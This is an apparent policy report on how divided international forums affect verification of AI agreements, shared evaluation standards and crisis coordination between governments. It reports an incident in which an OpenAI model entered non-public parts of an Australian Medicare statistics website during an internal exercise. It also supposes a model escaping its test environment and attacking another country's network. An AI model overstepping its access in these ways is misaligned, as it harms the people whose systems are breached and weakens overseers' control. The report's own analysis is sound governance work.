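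Hardware attestation is the least familiar of these. It relies on a cryptographic commitment, a short string that a computer calculates from a file. The string does not reveal the file's contents, but anyone who later receives the file can repeat the calculation to confirm that it is the same file.

In the scheme Harack and colleagues describe, a developer's data centre produces commitments for its code, data and models as it works. The developer later sends the encrypted files to a neutral data centre that the governments built and guard jointly. Computers there confirm that the files match the earlier commitments, check the files against the agreed rules and release only the results. Inspectors must also make sure that the developer has no unmonitored hardware on the site.

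Harack and colleagues think governments cannot yet verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing but could probably do so after about five years of serious effort. They are less sure about detecting AI emergencies, and they expect compliance with detailed rules on AI-enabled weapons to remain very hard to verify. Governments could already verify an agreement to pool resources for a shared project, since members can see what a joint institution does with their money and chips.

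The study deliberately adopts assumptions that make verification harder, such as that developers will be able to spread training across many small sites with little loss of efficiency. This makes its optimistic findings about the technology more credible, but the five years begin only when governments decide to try. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which draws on a literature review and 18 expert interviews, also warns that researchers have not yet examined many implementation questions in any detail.

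Fragmentation does little harm to national intelligence, because each government collects its own. Registers suffer more, because chips cross borders and a record in one country may make sense only when compared with a record in another.

A possible sign of chip smuggling appears only when Chinese and Malaysian customs data are compared. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of corresponding exports. Epoch AI considers the $3.2 billion gap consistent with large-scale smuggling. Trade statistics can also disagree for innocent reasons, so the gap justifies an investigation but doesn't prove smuggling. C4ADS (2026), which investigates illicit networks, likewise found that Chinese buyers obtain restricted chips by exploiting poor coordination between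 jurisdictions.

Even a shared register would need inspectors to count the chips and find discrepancies. For example, in its work on smuggling, Epoch AI cites Bloomberg reporting which suggests that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud provider, had tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centres than it had imported.

### A training run split between two blocs

Suppose a rule requires an audit of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations). Two blocs have adopted the rule and keep separate registers. A developer trains a model with 0.6 × 10^26 operations in bloc A, then moves it to bloc B and trains it with another 0.6 × 10^26.

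| Record | Operations | Above the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| Bloc A's register | 0.6 × 10^26 | No |
| Bloc B's register | 0.6 × 10^26 | No |
| Both records together | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes |

Both registers are accurate, and the developer has not lied. The developer may not be trying to avoid the audit. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) expect in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that power shortages may lead companies to spread training over several locations anyway.

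Each half could also finish quickly. Colossus, the most powerful AI supercomputer that Pilz and colleagues knew of in March 2025, could perform up to 2 × 10^20 operations a second. At 40% of that speed, a reasonable guess for real training, it would complete 0.6 × 10^26 operations in about nine days. An inspector who visited every three months could easily miss a run that short, so the registers would need continuous records.

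They would not need to exchange much. The smallest useful exchange works like this:

1. When training stops in bloc A, the register there stores a commitment for the finished model, which serves as its fingerprint, and the total number of operations so far.
2. Before training resumes in bloc B, the developer submits the fingerprint of the model it is starting from.
3. Officials in bloc B send the fingerprint to bloc A and ask whether it matches an earlier model.
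4. Officials in bloc A find the match and reply with the total, 0.6 × 10^26. Officials in bloc B add their own 0.6 × 10^26 and require an audit.

The registers have therefore exchanged only one fingerprint and one number, without sharing the model, its training data or the developer's name. They could even replace the number with a yes or no. Bloc B's half is 0.4 × 10^26 operations below the threshold, so its officials only need to know whether the earlier total was larger than that.

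For this to work, the registers have to record runs well below the audit threshold, or there will be nothing to match. If they record every run of at least 10^25 operations, a developer would have to split a run into at least eleven pieces to exceed 10^26 without appearing in either register. The two blocs also have to calculate fingerprints the same way and agree on what counts as an operation, since chips can do more calculations per second when each one is less precise.

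A dishonest developer could evade the exchange by changing a single number in the model before moving it, which would produce a completely different fingerprint. Officials could respond by demanding proof of origin for any partly trained model without a match, or by having a neutral data centre compare the two versions. The developer might instead train a new model on the old one's answers, so that no file moves between the blocs. Detecting this would probably require hardware monitoring, an insider or good intelligence.

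Officials can also cheat. For example, those in bloc A could protect a favoured company by falsely replying that they had found no match. Two registers with compatible formats would solve the arithmetic problem without a common organisation, but each bloc would still need a way to check the other's entries.

### Could the United States and China manage alone?

The UN panel puts the United States' share of the computing power in the largest known AI supercomputers at 75% and China's at 15%, so an arrangement between the two countries could cover about 90% of it, whatever the other forums did. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that international cooperation may be unnecessary if the United States keeps its lead through export controls and very strong security. Domestic regulation might then be enough, at least in the short term.

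Pilz and colleagues report the same percentages, using data that end in March 2025 and cover an estimated 10–20% of all AI supercomputer capacity. They believe the shares are still broadly representative. Newer estimates include Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, but they measure different things.

| What the estimate counts | United States | China |
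|---|---|---|
| Location of the largest known supercomputers, March 2025 (Pilz and colleagues) | 75% | 15% |
| Where AI computing power has ended up since 2022 (Epoch AI) | 72% | About 10% |
| Ownership at the end of 2025, without smuggled or rented chips (Epoch AI) | Over 70% for five companies alone | Just over 5% |
| Everything Chinese users can reach, including smuggled and rented chips (ChinaTalk) | Not estimated | About 14% |

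All of these support the point that two countries dominate, but even 10% of the world's AI computing power is a lot. ChinaTalk cites a world total equivalent to about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips, so a tenth would be two million. Running at 40% of their maximum speed for 90 days, those two million chips could support the following training runs.

| Size of run | H100s needed for 90 days | Runs possible at once |
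|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations | 32,000 | About 60 |
| 10^27 operations | 320,000 | About 6 |
| 10^28 operations | 3.2 million | None |

These are upper limits, because the chips belong to many owners who use them for other work. Still, a bilateral arrangement would work much better for a rule covering only the very largest runs than for the 10^26 rule in the example. Better algorithms also let developers achieve more with the same computing power. If governments lowered the threshold to keep up, they would have to worry more about third countries.

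A chip's location does not show who is using it. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese users have access to the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s, including about 1.03 million in foreign data centres that they use remotely. The plausible range for the remote portion is 0.6 to 1.8 million. The largest overseas projects are in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers how much of their capacity served Chinese companies, and none would say.

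Chinese developers can run a whole training job on these rented chips inside one foreign data centre and collect the model at the end. ChinaTalk's argument that long-distance delays make large-scale training doubtful is therefore not very convincing. Smuggled chips add roughly 450,000 H100-equivalents, so about half of the computing power available to Chinese users may be abroad or missing from official import records.

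Until recently the United States did little to restrict remote use of advanced chips. In May the Commerce Department's export-control bureau confirmed that exporters needed a licence to supply these chips to Chinese companies (BIS, 2026). But since 2009 the bureau had taken the view that renting out computing power was not an export, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent chips in Malaysia that it would have needed a licence to buy.

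A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes much of that gap. BIS says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already provide such access have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

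"Significant" means more than 12 million units on an official scale that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations, or about 760 H100s. At 40% of maximum speed, that many chips would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, so the licensing threshold is low enough to catch any site that could do a run of that size in a reasonable time. The rule also adds up capacity across linked data centres, much as the pooled registers would add up operations.

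The rule could give Washington much better information about Chinese training abroad, but it is a poor substitute for mutual verification because it gives Beijing no information about American developers. It also applies to chips under American export controls, but Epoch AI found that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia, at least on paper, as China's leading source of AI computing power. If Chinese developers respond to the rule by using more Huawei chips, Washington will learn less about them from American licensing records.

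The division between forums could matter most in the host countries. The new rule adds licensing requirements for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk that chips will be diverted. Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil have signed the WAICO agreement, while Singapore belongs to the Network. A deal between Washington and Beijing, perhaps reached through their own dialogue on AI, would require governments like these to admit inspectors or share records. Each could agree to do so without all of them joining one forum. But if the two forums adopted incompatible registers, a host might have to choose which to use or pay for both.

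### How nuclear inspectors share the work

In nuclear inspection, two inspectorates can cover the same sites. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Argentina and Brazil, once nuclear rivals, also have a joint agency, ABACC, whose task is to verify that all nuclear material in both countries serves only peaceful purposes (Dias, 2024).

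Argentina and Brazil accepted verification by the IAEA as well as ABACC. The two governments and the two agencies signed an agreement in December 1991, which entered into force in March 1994. *The NSG decision on sensitive nuclear transfers* (Jonas, Carlson and Goorevich, 2012) describes joint inspections by the agencies, with personnel from both countries.

This duplication is tolerable because, under the rules summarised by NTI (the Nuclear Threat Initiative), the agencies coordinate and avoid unnecessary repetition, but each draws its own conclusions. The IAEA makes independent measurements and also takes account of how well ABACC's system works, so it does not start from nothing. Argentina and Brazil can see each other's activities directly, and other governments get a judgement from an agency that neither country controls.

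Euratom, the European nuclear community, reached a similar arrangement, but it already had its own inspectors when the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gave the IAEA a role in checking most of its members. The two organisations signed a safeguards agreement in 1973, and in 1992 they agreed to share more equipment and inspection work while still reaching separate conclusions. European governments could keep their regional system because they also accepted outside checks on it.

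If the United States and China inspected each other's AI facilities, their arrangement would resemble the one Argentina and Brazil made for their nuclear facilities in 1991, except that no established global agency would confirm the results. They could still keep common accounts and let each side take its own measurements, as Argentina and Brazil did. Inspectors can weigh uranium years after a country produced it, but a finished training run leaves little behind except the model and whatever records the machines kept, so the two countries would have to agree on these measures before training began.

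A country can also use a second inspectorate as an excuse to refuse wider inspections. The IAEA's Additional Protocol gives inspectors wider access than ordinary safeguards do, and many countries have accepted it. Brazil argues that ABACC is a substitute for the Protocol, according to Hiroshima for Peace. The United States and China could make the same argument about a bilateral AI arrangement if other countries later asked to conduct their own inspections.

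## What does fragmentation do to shared evaluation standards?

Inspectors could prove that a safety test ran on a particular model and still disagree about what the score means. Two competent evaluators can give the same model quite different scores, so a government that relies on a test done elsewhere needs to know how the evaluators ran it, and developers have a reason to care who does the testing.

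Much of the public evidence comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), whose members are government evaluators from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. They have published three joint tests. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024) describes the pilot. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a multilingual test, and *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of AI agents.

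| | Pilot, November 2024 | Multilingual test, February 2025 | Agent test, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Led by | United States, Britain, Singapore | Singapore | Singapore and Britain |
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Two for fraud and data leaks, two for hacking; names withheld |
| Material | Three public benchmarks | Ten languages, with over 6,000 newly translated prompts | 156 tasks in each of nine languages, plus 119 hacking tasks |
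| Result | Scores up to 9.4 points apart | 85% and 74% of answers acceptable | 46% and 23% of fraud and leak tasks passed |

The members cared more about method than scores. The agent results in particular are a poor measure of safety by itself, because an agent could fail a harmless task by refusing it or by using a tool incorrectly.

### Why competent evaluators disagree

In the pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes gave Llama the same school mathematics problems. Singapore first marked 89.9% of the answers correct, Britain 94.8% and the United States 96.4%. The institutes compared their code and transcripts and found that their programs extracted answers differently and allowed the model different amounts of text. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%, so more than half of the mistakes it had first recorded came from the test setup.

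A gap remained on a reading test after debugging because the institutes had chosen different prompts. The American team asked the model to reason step by step, refined its instructions, and got a score of 82.7. Singapore and Britain both used basic instructions, but Singapore included four examples and got 77.5, while Britain included none and got 73.3. If a rule had applied to any model scoring above 80, only the American result would have triggered it. When a test measures a dangerous ability, an evaluator who puts less effort into prompting makes the model look safer.

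**The number of attempts** also affects the reported score. One of the hacking benchmarks had 79 tasks, and two models tried each task ten times. One model solved 45 of the tasks on only some attempts, and the other model did so for 39. If a model solves a task on 20% of its attempts, it has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten. An evaluator interested in typical performance would report 20%, but one worried about a persistent attacker would report 89%.

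Removing a single tool had no significant effect on the hacking scores, and doubling the amount of text a model could use hardly helped. But the models were weak on the harder benchmark, and a more capable model might have made better use of the tool and the extra text. *International joint testing exercise*, a shorter account of the same exercise by the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that faults in the test machines affected 13–40% of the tasks the models failed. The two accounts differ on which model did worse when the evaluators made its output more random.

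Language can change the test itself. Canadian evaluators translated prompts into Cantonese and judged the answers as they would apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to tempt the model into violating the copyright on T.S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*, but the copyright had already expired in Canada, so helping the user was legal there.

Grading is probably the hardest difference to remove. The members used language models to grade answers and then had people check them. In the multilingual test, the automated grader disagreed with the human one on 18.9% of Japanese answers, 15% of Telugu answers and 10.6% of Mandarin answers. Often the tested model gave a warning followed by harmful help, and the automated grader counted the answer as safe because of the warning. Disagreement was higher for agents, averaging about 23% for one automated grader and 28% for another.

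Human graders did not always agree either. Some tasks had no obvious right answer, such as whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the patient's name.

### What the Network has agreed

In December 2025, the members replaced "AI Safety Institutes" in the Network's name with a reference to measurement and science. The British government's press release, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025), linked the change to the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Britain became the Network's coordinator.

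The American government is blunter about its own aims. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), from the standards agency that houses the American testing centre, lists promoting innovation, reflecting American values and countering "authoritarian influence". China therefore seems unlikely to join soon, whatever technical work the Network does.

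UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out the agreed principles that the members published in February 2026. Evaluators should decide what they are testing for before they begin, publish enough for others to repeat the test, check their results for faults and state how uncertain they are. They should also consider different languages and cultures. These principles are general enough that a Chinese evaluator could probably accept all of them.

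The members did not agree on some harder questions, including whether every test needs a theory of how the measured ability could cause harm and how much freedom evaluators should have in writing reports. They also had not settled how to test a whole AI system rather than the model inside it, or which details evaluators should keep secret because they might help someone misuse a model.

In July the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first detailed guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It handles the disagreements in the pilot sensibly by requiring evaluators to grade answers in the same way, but letting them prompt models differently when they want to find out the best each model can do. Under this rule, Singapore's first mathematics score was an error to fix, while the three reading scores measured slightly different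 things.

The Network also advises evaluators to improve their prompts on one set of questions and run the final test on another, so that they don't tune the prompts to the test questions. It suggests starting with 70–80% of the questions for improvement and 20–30% for the final test. It also recommends comparing automated grades with human ones on a sample of answers, and recording which company's servers ran the model, since the same model can perform differently on different servers.

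The guidance covers only existing automated tests, mostly of ability. It leaves out attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, and studies of whether a model helps people do something dangerous. It also does not cover how to interpret the results. These are some of the most important questions in frontier safety, so the Network has agreed on the easier part first. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the members will now work on further guidance, particularly on agents.

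### Other evaluation schemes

| Scheme | Who can take part | What a developer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| The Network | Ten members; anyone can use its published guidance | Nothing |
| Chinese evaluation initiative | Organisations worldwide, by invitation from its founder | Nothing |
| European standards | Experts, mainly through European national standards bodies | Obey the AI Act; following the standards is one way to show this |
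| US pre-release access | The US government and developers that volunteer | Nothing, unless it makes an agreement |

In July 2026, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology launched an initiative in Geneva that is more open than the Network. It invites cooperation but does not yet provide a common method. Chinese authorities also began building a domestic safety benchmark that month. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that the benchmark addresses problems such as data leaks and false answers. If the academy's partners adopted it, it could become an alternative to the methods the Network's members use.

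European standards have more legal force. A joint committee of two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, writes technical standards to support the AI Act. If the European Commission formally accepts a standard, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. Tanner and colleagues report that participants in the Brookings forum considered the approval of the committee's first standard one of the summer's successes.

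The EU also has a code of practice for general-purpose models. Its safety chapter requires evaluations to be reproducible and to measure what they are supposed to measure, both in the test and in real use. These requirements overlap with the Network's principles, and since the EU is a member, its rules and the Network's guidance have a fair chance of staying compatible.

The American executive order on pre-release access does not directly mention testing. It puts the Treasury and two security agencies in charge and gives NIST only a consultative role. It is unclear whether this arrangement will connect to the testing centre's own agreements with developers, so fragmentation can occur even within one government. Foreign evaluators have no right to take part in either.

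None of the Network's three published exercises included a Chinese institution. The first two did not test a Chinese model, and the members withheld the names of the models in the third, which tested agents. The members did test models in Mandarin, using evaluators from Australia and Singapore.

Evaluators can test another country's model without that country's cooperation if the developer publishes its weights, the numbers that allow others to run it. In 2025, for example, NIST's centre evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. But such a test does not show that Chinese evaluators would accept the result. A joint test would be more useful for finding that out, because both sides would have to explain any difference in their scores, as the American and Singaporean institutes did in the pilot.

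### How developers might choose a certifier

If governments or customers began to ask for safety certificates, AI developers would need to choose a certifier. Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole studied this kind of choice in *A Model of Forum Shopping* (2006). In their model, the owner of a technology needs an outside certifier to persuade people to use it. A strict certifier is more convincing but also more likely to reject the technology, so the owner chooses the most lenient one that users will still believe.

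As an example, assume that 70% of AI models are safe and that safe models always pass. Users will adopt a certified model only if they are at least 90% confident that it is safe. If a certifier catches a share *c* of unsafe models, users' confidence in its certificate should be:

0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3(1 − *c*))

The table shows what would happen if each of three certifiers tested 1,000 models.

| Certifier | Unsafe models caught | Safe models passed | Unsafe models passed | Confidence |
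|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 90% | 700 | 30 | 96% |
| Moderate | 75% | 700 | 75 | 90.3% |
| Lenient | 50% | 700 | 150 | 82% |

A developer that is unsure about its model will choose the moderate certifier, because the lenient certificate would not persuade users and the strict certifier is more likely to reject the model. Forum shopping lowers the rigour of testing here, but only to the level users accept. A certifier that caught fewer than about 74% of unsafe models would get no business.

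This depends on users being able to tell the certifiers apart. If they cannot distinguish the moderate certifier from the lenient one, and the two are equally common, the pair will pass 1,400 safe models and 225 unsafe ones out of 2,000. Users' confidence in either certificate falls to 86%, which is too low for them to accept. The moderate certifier loses its value even though its work has not changed. Developers would have to use the strict certifier, provided users could still recognise it.

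A good reputation can also weaken testing. If 85% of models were safe, users would be 92% confident in a model with the lenient certificate, so developers could choose that certificate. Lerner and Tirole similarly found that owners of more attractive technologies can choose friendlier certifiers, while owners of less attractive ones need a stricter certifier or have to offer users something else, such as a lower price.

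The model is less reassuring when an unsafe AI system harms people who never chose to use it. Users might be satisfied with the moderate certifier, which passes 45 more unsafe systems than the strict one in the example. But if one of those systems helps a criminal shut down a hospital, the patients will have had no say in how much confidence in its safety was enough. This is a good reason for governments to set a minimum standard even if users are well informed.

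### Is it better to have several evaluators?

The EU's worry about a race to the bottom has some support from development finance, where World Bank staff may have rated projects more generously to keep borrowers. In AI, competition for developers' business is still limited because most models do not need a certificate.

Competition for access is a more immediate problem. Because developers control access, an evaluator who wants to see a company's next model has a reason to avoid embarrassing the company. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) argues that independence requires the ability to run and repeat a test, enough resources to continue and freedom to publish the results. Voluntary access does not guarantee any of these.

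A single international evaluator would reduce the scope for forum shopping, but its mistakes would affect everyone. In the pilot, the institutes discovered the faults in their mathematics test because three teams had run it. Different countries also notice different dangers. Kenya contributed ten tasks to the agent test that covered fraud risks from its own region, including phishing and impersonation.

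But not all ten members are independent evaluators. Adan and colleagues coded each member's role in the three exercises and found that the institutes leading an exercise also ran the models, with no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the three. In the agent test, Singapore's institute ran Kenya's tasks and provided the grading instructions. Kiswahili, one of the languages Kenya's team knows best, was among those in which the automated graders were least reliable.

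The documents do not show whether Kenya and Canada wanted a larger role. Adan and colleagues recommend giving each participant direct access to the models and the lead on at least one part of the test. They found no later published exercise by the whole Network, though the Singapore and South Korea institutes have since run a smaller one together. That exercise, reported in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), tested whether agents would reveal private information during 12 routine tasks, such as setting up a new employee.

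Whether more evaluators help also depends on how governments combine their results. Suppose two moderate certifiers each catch 75% of unsafe models and make their mistakes independently.

| Rule | Unsafe models caught | Confidence in an approved model |
|---|---|---|
| One certifier tests the model | 75% | 90.3% |
| The model must pass both tests | 94% | 97.4% |
| The model needs to pass either test | 56% | 84.2% |

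Two certifying organisations can make approval much more reliable or less reliable than one would, depending on whether a model must pass both tests or only one. If it must pass both, an unsafe model is approved only when both certifiers miss the problem. If it needs to pass only one, a developer whose model fails can try the other certifier.

Two certifiers that use the same benchmark and the same automated grader will tend to make the same mistakes, so requiring a model to pass both adds less protection. This is a reason to let Chinese, European and American evaluators keep some methods of their own. But safe models sometimes fail tests, and more would fail if they had to pass two. The extra delay is probably worth it when the tests are for a dangerous ability.

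### What mutual recognition would require

A mutual-recognition agreement that simply accepted any member's certificate would create the "pass either test" rule. To prevent this, the agreement would have to require developers to disclose every evaluator they had approached, including any that rejected the model or stopped before finishing. Evaluators would also need permission to share this information with one another.

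Governments do not need identical laws to recognise each other's tests. A 1998 agreement between the United States and the European Community let approved laboratories on each side test some telecommunications equipment against the other side's rules. An AI agreement could similarly let a Singaporean institute test a model against European requirements. This would be easier than asking Europe to accept Singapore's judgement of what counts as safe.

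The evaluators would have to identify exactly what they tested, including the model's version, the tools it could use and whether its safeguards were on. Recognition should lapse when the developer changes any of these enough to affect the result. Governments would also need the test logs, or a trusted person who could inspect them. Canada's institute has proposed publishing as much as possible while withholding material such as biological-weapons questions, which seems a reasonable compromise.

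Institutions that recognize each other's evaluations would have to check that the other evaluators were competent. One method would be to give each evaluator 20 models, each with one planted fault, and require it to find at least 13 of the faults. An evaluator that normally catches 75% of faults would pass about 90% of the time, but one that catches only 50% would still pass about 13% of the time. The institutions would therefore need to repeat the checks, using planted faults that resemble those in real models, for recognition to be reliable.

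China has shown some interest in recognition. After the APEC digital ministers' meeting in July, Wei Wei of China's industry ministry said that China would work with the other members towards compatible, mutually recognised standards (Zhu Yanran, 2026, *APEC数字和人工智能部长会议通过成都声明，加强安全治理协同*). APEC includes six of the Network's members, including the United States. But countries that recognise the same standard can still distrust each other's tests.

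Models with published weights would be the easiest to start with. American and Chinese evaluators could download the same file, run the same questions and compare their transcripts without asking a company for access. Closed models would be much harder, because the evaluators would need the developer's cooperation and their governments might not want a rival to see the results.

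## What does fragmentation do to crisis coordination?

Officials dealing with an AI system that is breaking into hospital networks may have only hours to act, while evaluators who get different scores can spend weeks comparing transcripts. The people who understand the system best may also work for a company in another country.

An international response has five steps, and divided forums can cause a failure at any of them:

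1. **Detect.** Someone has to notice the incident. The victim may see only odd traffic on its network, while the developer's logs show which model produced it. If the two are in countries that share no forum, nobody may put the evidence together.
2. **Attribute.** Investigators work out which model did the damage, who was running it and whether anyone intended the harm. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University warned in May 2026 that a government could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack, according to the newsletter *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.
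3. **Notify.** A government that knows about the danger warns others. With several forums available, officials may not know which to use, or may assume that a colleague has already raised the alarm elsewhere.
4. **Agree what happened.** Rival bodies may publish different accounts, and each government can then endorse the one that suits it.
5. **Act together.** Governments and companies close accounts, fix software or shut down servers. If only one bloc does this, the attacker can rent servers in the other.

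Having several channels can also create false confidence. Suppose officials think there is a 20% chance that a serious incident is under way, and that a warning is three times as likely to arrive if the incident is real. One warning raises the probability to 43%, and three independent warnings raise it to 87%. But if three forums all repeat the same company's report, the probability is still 43%. Officials can tell the difference only if each warning identifies its original source.

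### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The most important channel now being built is between the United States and China. Their officials held the two governments' first talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The talks produced no joint statement, but later that year Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. The two governments then held no formal discussion of AI risks for two years.

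President Trump visited China from 13 to 15 May 2026. Four days later, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that the two leaders had agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The ministry gave no agenda. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the talks to begin within four to eight weeks and to focus on keeping powerful models away from non-state actors.

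The US-China talks on AI began about four months later. China's commerce ministry described the first session as part of the two countries' regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Economic officials meeting in New York discussed sharing information about AI risks and giving early warnings (Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*).

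During Xi's visit to Washington, which ended on 25 September, the two governments agreed to establish an AI dialogue and a separate incident channel. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are nearly identical and only a few sentences long. The White House promised the next exchange "by November" and the Chinese government "in November".

The two texts also use different names for the technology. The White House announced that both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Chinese version still calls it AI. The difference probably has no practical effect, but a channel for "SI incidents" will need a definition of SI.

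The governments apparently ran out of time to settle the details. In early October, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by 玉渊谭天, an account linked to Chinese state television, cited people involved in the Chinese negotiations who expected to take up specific problems in November. It proposed that China and the United States define what counts as a major risk and decide which incidents to report, how quickly, and what information to share. It also called for some consequence for failing to report.

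On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue and that the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Secretary of State Marco Rubio was more cautious the same day, telling reporters that officials had talked at a technical level, "but we don't have anything to announce" (IANS, *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026)).

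Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without a human involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Nine days later, neither government had explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

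| Status in early December 2026 | Subject |
|---|---|
| In both governments' September statements | A dialogue on AI risks and benefits; an incident channel; further work on crisis communications between the two militaries |
| Described by American officials | Exchanging methods for testing models; prompt warning of serious incidents; human involvement in major military operations |
| Not public | Who staffs the channel; which incidents trigger an alert; what an alert must contain; what either side does next |

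Neither government appears to have announced a November session or published rules for the channel since Shenzhen, though officials may have met privately. The two leaders' next chance to settle the matter is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### Can two governments manage a crisis alone?

A bilateral line between Washington and Beijing is most useful for preventing misunderstandings. If an American model escaped its test environment and attacked a Chinese network, Washington could quickly explain that nobody had ordered the attack. It might also share details that it would never give to a UN meeting. Because the two countries dominate frontier AI, a line between them would cover many of the worst cases.

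The line would work much better if both sides had already agreed on what an alert means. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argues that the two sides lack common criteria for sending one and a common understanding of how to respond. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports this view and cites Kyle Chan of Brookings, who suggests starting with technical information that reveals nothing sensitive.

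Governments can also leave an existing crisis channel unanswered. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence chiefs. China declined, although the two militaries had had a direct telephone link since 2008. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*, argue for regular contact before anything goes wrong. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar from the late 1980s, through centres that exchanged routine notices about missiles. Staff who handle messages every week will notice when the equipment fails or a message is unusual.

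The bilateral line does much less for other countries. The published texts don't require the United States or China to pass on a warning to other countries, even if the danger is greater in Kenya or Australia. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University argues that AI governance must not become a closed club of a few technological powers. Chinese foreign minister Wang Yi wants the United States and China to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026).

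The line therefore lets the two main rivals talk privately, which wider forums cannot offer. The line would weaken those forums if the two governments treated their own conversation as sufficient. This has not happened yet, mainly because no wider forum has an alert system that the line could displace.

### Three months of silence over Medicare

In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government website for Medicare statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, EconoTimes reports. Nobody told the Australian government until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

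The United States and Australia are close allies, so rivalry between blocs cannot explain the delay in warning Australia. Slow detection may explain some of it, depending on when OpenAI noticed what the model had done. But even if OpenAI had noticed within an hour, no international forum would have required it to warn Australia.

- **The Network.** Australia and the United States both belong to it, but members have no duty to report incidents to one another.
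- **The G7 code of conduct.** It asks developers to work towards sharing information about incidents. It is voluntary and sets no deadline.
- **The EU's code of practice.** Companies that sign its safety chapter, including OpenAI, agree to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days of learning that their model was involved. The report goes to the EU's AI Office, which need not tell Australia. The duty also may not cover a model that was still in training.
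- **The UN's cyber directory.** Since 2024 governments have been able to list diplomatic and technical contacts for cyber incidents. The directory helps an official find the right person to call, but it does not oblige anyone to call.

California's frontier-model law, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office. But its loss-of-control category covers only incidents that cause death or injury, so it probably did not apply either.

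General international law comes a little closer. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for failing to warn British warships about mines in its waters. Some lawyers think governments have a similar duty to warn about cyberattacks from their territory, but others doubt it. Any such duty would apply only if the American government knew about the breach, and OpenAI is a private company.

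The Medicare case is better evidence of a missing duty than of harm from fragmentation. Merging every existing AI forum into one would not have helped if the new body had kept the same voluntary terms. Fragmentation does make the duty harder to create, because the United States would have to accept it and has so far preferred arrangements that do not bind its companies.

### How engineers handled PHP

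The response to two flaws in PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, was much faster. Security researchers found the flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models and reported them to PHP's maintainers. The maintainers released emergency fixes on 21 October 2026, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026).

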